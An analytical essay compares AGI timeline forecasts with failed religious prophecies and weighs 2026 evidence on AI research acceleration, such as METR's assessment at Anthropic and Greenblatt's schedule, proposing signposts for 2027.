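Kelly found that groups fare better when their prophecy rests on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when it rests on a leader's private revelations. Melton thought that a group survives if the prediction is only one part of its beliefs and social life. Reinterpretation works best when nobody can check it. Southcott's followers could believe indefinitely that her child was in heaven, but when the disciple who had taught them this predicted the child's return in 1820, he lost his credibility within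 the year.

### How AGI forecasting compares

Critics say AGI forecasters evade failure mainly by setting a later date, blaming an outside cause such as a slowdown, or redefining AGI so that it has already arrived. These evasions match Zygmunt's three responses to failed prophecy. But the political experts Tetlock studied made similar excuses without being called millenarian. The religious cases therefore add little evidence that AGI forecasters are a special kind of believer, and any resemblance to religious believers has to come from how the forecasters hold their views.

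**Stated probabilities.** The spirit that Universal Link followed called its plan "absolute," and Martin had her followers wait for the saucers at particular hours. The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions that allow for AGI arriving decades late. Landau-Taylor thinks such caution is part of the pattern. He argues that scrupulous thinkers offer only models and scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong, while activists and journalists repeat the vivid version without the caveats. This happened to *AI 2027*, whose title encouraged it. His objection is weaker against the project's November 2026 forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027.

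The prophets in these cases changed their dates only after the dates had passed, and always to later ones. AGI forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, usually before those dates arrived. The direction of a revision proves little by itself, because a prophet could also move a date earlier after having a vision. More importantly, the forecasters mostly cited test results and errors in their models as reasons for their revisions, and outsiders could look these up.

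**Dependence on a leader.** Martin's group did not survive her loss of interest in the prophecy. Belief in short timelines doesn't depend on any one person. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky did more than anyone to spread the idea that superintelligence was coming. He now denounces forecasting dates, but others still do it. This counts in the forecasters' favor as evidence of independent judgment, but Kelly's finding implies that their belief should also survive a missed date more easily than Martin's did. Kokotajlo's readers would still have METR's graphs if he gave up, just as Miller's followers still had the Bible after he admitted his mistake.

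People who have given up a lot for a prediction can find it hard to abandon. Laughead had lost his job and his reputation, and Family Radio's followers had sold their possessions. Landau-Taylor mentions people who respond to apocalyptic fears by forgoing children or no longer saving for retirement. Someone who did this because of AGI would find it painful to conclude that it was decades away. Staff at AI companies have salaries and shares that depend partly on the idea that AGI is near. Public forecasters seem to lose little by postponing a date, since Kokotajlo and Lifland both did so in 2025 and kept their jobs and their audience. They would lose more by abandoning the whole view, and neither has tried to, so their postponements don't show how free they are to do that.

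The apparent outsiders who confirmed the prophecy in Martin's group were psychologists pretending to believe it. AGI forecasters have hostile critics, some of whom have found real errors. Landau-Taylor dismisses the forecasters' quantitative models as "garbage in, garbage out" and says collecting experts' guesses about superintelligence is uninformative. He may be right about the guesses. But many forecasts extrapolate measured trends, and forecasters predicted test scores for 2025 fairly well, whereas nobody could have measured progress toward Martin's flood before it was due.

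These checks apply to progress toward AGI, and much less to the claim that AGI will transform or destroy the world. Someone who believes superintelligence will save humanity can point to a rising graph, but the graph doesn't test that belief. The comparison with prophecy is therefore much stronger for these hopes and fears than for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### A base rate of zero

If every millenarian prophecy has failed, it seems reasonable to expect the next one to fail, but putting its chance of success at 0.00% goes too far. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 100 failures and no successes, gives the next prophecy a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%. A longer record of failures lowers this figure, but never to zero.

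A literal probability of zero would also make the skeptic's view impossible to refute, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 can still learn from strong evidence.

The record could also never have included a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be here to count it. That explains only the failed predictions of extinction, since people would have noticed the arrival of a utopia or the collapse of a civilization.

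The larger difficulty is deciding which past predictions to count. AGI forecasts resemble religious prophecies in some ways, technological fears in others, and ordinary predictions about machines in others, and each group has a different track record.

The religious prophecies described here relied on scripture or revelation, and all of them failed. Landau-Taylor's technological fears also failed, in that civilization survived, but several were partly right. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization from the air. It did not, but air forces devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the war killed around 7% of Europe's population.

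Some feared disasters didn't happen because people acted to prevent them. Landau-Taylor says that pollution proved manageable because wealthy countries required cleaner factories in the 1970s and industry replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. If we count these fears as false prophecies, we fail to distinguish warnings that worked from baseless ones.

Predictions about what machines will be able to do have the best record of coming true but a poor record on dates. Muehlhauser quotes Herbert Simon's prediction in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about four decades. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," which put it between about 1972 and 1989. It was at least three decades late. More recently, most AI researchers erred in the other direction, expecting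 the great mathematical proofs decades later than they arrived.

This last group is the right comparison for a timeline forecast, because the disputed claim is that a machine will have certain abilities by a certain year. The Effective Altruism Forum author accepts that AGI will probably exist eventually, so the disagreement is about the date. Failed apocalypses are weak evidence about when a technology that both sides expect will arrive. The record of predictions about machines suggests giving AGI a much wider range of dates than most short-timeline forecasters did before 2020, with room for it to arrive earlier or later than expected.

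The religious record is more relevant to claims about what AGI will do once it exists. Landau-Taylor complains that people leap from showing that an apocalypse is possible to claiming that it will happen soon. Someone who argues from a rising test score to the end of the world in 2030 has made that leap, and needs a separate argument for each step in between. He advises judging each prediction, including those about AI, on its technical merits. The base-rate question in the forum post does not allow for that.

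## What could refute a forecast before its date

Anyone who forecasts AGI for 2027 should also expect certain things to happen in 2026, and critics can check those without waiting for 2027. Anthropic published hardly any such predictions with its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt supplied some in late 2025, and most of their dates have now passed.

### Greenblatt's schedule

Greenblatt first had to settle what "powerful AI" would be able to do. In his post for Redwood Research, he worked from Amodei's description and inferred three abilities:

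- It could do AI research almost entirely without people, and advance the field at least about as fast as human researchers do.
- In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There would be enough copies to take on perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

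Greenblatt will judge the forecast by these abilities at the start of July 2027. He expected the ability to do AI research to be the easiest to judge, because staff at AI companies would know whether AI had taken over their work. The other two could take longer to settle, since AI would have to learn the details of each job first.

Greenblatt then derived a schedule from the AI 2027 scenario. He judged that the world in October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. In the scenario, AI as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" arrives 27 months after that point. He took Anthropic's date to be March 2027, which left 17 months, so he compressed the scenario's 27 months of events into about 60% of the time.

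| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | virtually all |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | virtually all |
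| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | virtually all |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. His forecast for December 2026 was similar to the March 2026 row, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks of nearly a day.

The two forecasts diverged so quickly that he could say in advance how he would react. If the predictions in the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If 2026 went roughly as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its forecast was wrong without waiting for July 2027.

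### The schedule against 2026

The schedule's predictions about task length have been poor. Its September row has AI completing most engineering tasks that would take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most tasks of two to eight hours without help. OpenAI isn't Anthropic, and its researchers choose which tasks to hand over, but those differences can't plausibly explain a gap between hours and months.

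AI was ahead of schedule on one kind of work. Greenblatt had pictured AI completing huge software projects whose results are easy to check, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language, in October or November 2026. By April he was reporting in another post for Redwood Research that AI could often do massive jobs of this general kind.

The speed-up is harder to judge because people measure it in different units. Greenblatt's multiplier is about value. A 2x speed-up means that AI helps a company as much as if its engineers did everything twice as fast, including meetings. Most published figures measure something else:

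- **Time per task.** METR (2026) ran a trial with open-source developers using late-2025 AI. Those who had taken part in its earlier study took 18% less time with AI, which is a speed-up of about 1.2x, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both results were compatible with no speed-up at all, and METR warned that the developers and tasks missing from the trial may have been the ones that benefited most.
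- **Self-reports.** In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of the work. The value figure is the one to compare with the schedule's 1.8x for March. The same people expected a gain of only 2.5x by March 2027, when the schedule has AI doing everything.
- **Code.** Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that it still implied an uplift of more than 2x. The schedule's figure for June was almost 3x.

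Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. Taken literally, that is far above the schedule's 5x for September.

Anthropic's forecast looks far off track by the table's column on tasks but on track by its column on engineers' speed. Greenblatt had assumed the two measures would move together. One possible explanation is that AI makes engineers much faster while they supervise it closely, long before it can work alone for weeks. If so, the column on tasks is the better guide to the forecast, because powerful AI has to be able to work without supervision.

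The December row hasn't come true, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most of the time at writing the code that serves its models. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's published chart of how much of its research work AI does, and the result put full automation of research in late 2027, not February.

Anthropic's leaders have become more cautious about the date. In September 2025, co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still held something like the early-2027 forecast. He later put the odds that AI will train a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Powerful AI in Greenblatt's sense could do this, so Clark's odds of powerful AI by early 2027 can hardly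 be higher than 30%.

In April, by contrast, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just below 30%. He did so before METR's report on Anthropic, which found faster progress than he had expected.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

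The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' are. METR's overall judgment was "around twice," and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

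METR also guessed that AI itself was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) didn't explain the change. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

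Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains that AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace by themselves.

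Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, improving methods m times as fast with the same computing power takes m² times as much labor. Cotra is uncertain about m, so she gets a range of 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, although both numbers are very rough.

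Greenblatt's own estimate in 2025 was similar. He thought making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and he gave a 15% chance to a speed-up of more than 10x by the end of 2026.

### A model that failed by being too slow

METR's report also tested the AI Futures Project's model, whose most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to what METR found. The quantity at stake is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress, which Lifland and colleagues put at about 1.7. (The acceleration METR measured is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.)

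This was a real test of a timeline model, years before some of the dates the model had produced. The group had committed to probabilities, and outsiders then measured a result that was very unlikely under the model. Popper would have let scientists treat such a result as a refutation if they could reproduce it.

The model failed because it was too slow, so its failure gives no comfort to people with longer timelines. Anyone whose model implied even slower acceleration did worse. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

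The result isn't yet strong enough to refute the model. METR thought the true acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI causes 80% of it, the factor is about 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end.

The 80% is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for the extra computing power, he puts AI's share below 50%. The factor would then be under 1.45, which should have surprised the AI Futures Project much less. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and the training of finished models draw on separate budgets.

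### Rival views that agree until late

Tests like this are rare partly because people who disagree about AGI often expect the same things for the next few months. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI is now progressing at twice its old rate. One expects that rate to hold, and the other expects it to double every six months. The table shows the average rate each should expect someone to measure.

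| Measured over the next | Steady rate | Rate doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0x | 2.4x |
| 6 months | 2.0x | 2.9x |
| 12 months | 2.0x | 4.3x |

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was too wide to tell 2.0 from 2.4, and 2.9 would also be hard to distinguish. Yet the second forecaster expects that by the end of the year the rate will have reached 8x and progress will be more than twice what the first forecaster expects.

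Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI's abilities and checked how well each predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to say whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, because Claude Mythos might have been a single jump that Anthropic achieved by using an unusually large amount of computing power. Someone who expected a steady trend could accept that explanation.

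Forecasters can also agree about the next milestone and disagree about what follows. Greenblatt thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after AI that does all of a company's engineering. Even if the prediction in the December row had come true, he would still have thought powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive by early 2027.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, better models have to supply more research labor, that labor has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better models again, all without more computing power. People can observe this loop only in part before AI does the research, so forecasts that put superintelligence soon after automation remain largely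 untested until then.

Greenblatt avoided this problem by assuming fairly smooth progress. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough can reject every row of the schedule, but should then say what would show that the breakthrough isn't coming. Otherwise nothing that happens before the date can count against their forecast.

### Evidence that stays inside companies

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible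 interpretations, so access to it would not have settled the disagreement.

The result is hard for outsiders to check because it depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that argument untenable.

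Companies can also give different impressions in public and in private. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below 2x in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private figures.

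The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the number was to a threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI that doubles the pace of progress counts as "dramatic acceleration." METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

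Staff surveys are a poor substitute for data. METR (2026) criticized the one in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in its employees' productivity, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if the figure were real. He asked the company to publish the survey question and say how long people had spent answering it.

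Outsiders who ignored company staff because of the staff's incentives did worse this year than those who believed them. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and that people inside the companies had been saying loudly that timelines were short. But outsiders can't rely on insiders' enthusiasm, because insiders would sound much the same if they were wrong. Sarma and colleagues and METR's visit both suggest letting independent evaluators see the data. Sarma and colleagues propose a trusted consortium through which companies could share it with regulators.

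### Forecasts that change what happens

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development, preferably through an international agreement. If they persuade people to do so, SAR won't arrive in 2027, and we will never learn whether it would have arrived without the slowdown.

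A conditional forecast is like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. The group could prevent arguments over Anthropic's training delay, and over any later delays, by stating how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

It could also publish a second, unconditional number. Suppose it gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent it. The unconditional chance is then 56%, which readers could score whatever governments and companies do. Readers could also still check predictions for dates before a slowdown, such as those for June 2027 if companies agree to a pause that September.

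Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." If investors fund large data centers because they believe AGI is close, AGI's early arrival would partly reflect that belief. The forecast would still be right about the date, but that would be weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

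### Signposts for 2027

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. The table adds observations that would count against short timelines.

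| What to watch | Counts against short timelines | Counts against long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress at Anthropic, if someone measures it again | 1.3x or less, or a gain that comes mostly from computing power | 3x or more, with similar results at other companies |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | Still below 50% in the summer | Above 80% by the summer |
| Software projects lasting several weeks | AI usually fails unless the results are easy to check | AI usually completes ordinary ones alone |
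| The share of AI research that AI does | Well under half at the end of the year | More than half, while progress speeds up |
| Greenblatt's three abilities at the start of July | AI has none of them, which refutes Anthropic's forecast | AI has any of them |
| A Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of December | It hasn't arrived, and nobody slowed AI down much | It has arrived |

The 50% line for OpenAI's agents comes from extending their recent progress. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, which means the odds of success grew about 3.6-fold in seven months. The same growth over the next seven months would bring the rate to about 66% in May 2027. A rate still below 50% that summer would suggest that progress toward unsupervised work has slowed, although the rate could also stay low because OpenAI's researchers gave the agents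 harder tasks.

The row on the share of AI research needs its second condition because automating research doesn't necessarily speed it up. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may have to automate more and more research just to maintain their current pace. METR's report was valuable because it measured the pace of progress as well as how much people used AI.

The last row is the strongest test of short timelines. If the AI Futures Project's "likely" means about 70%, and a skeptic gives SAR in 2027 a 5% chance, a year without it would favor the skeptic by about three to one, and its arrival would favor the group by 14 to one. Mowshowitz reports that Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's figures, which put Claude in the lead on the company's internal research by mid-2027. Critics could check that projection six months before the deadline if Anthropic let outsiders see the evidence.

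Sarma and colleagues caution against treating any such list as a set of trip wires. AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and governments changed little in response to any one of them. The indicators Sarma and colleagues list can also go out of date quickly. In early 2026 they described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September the best score was 94%.
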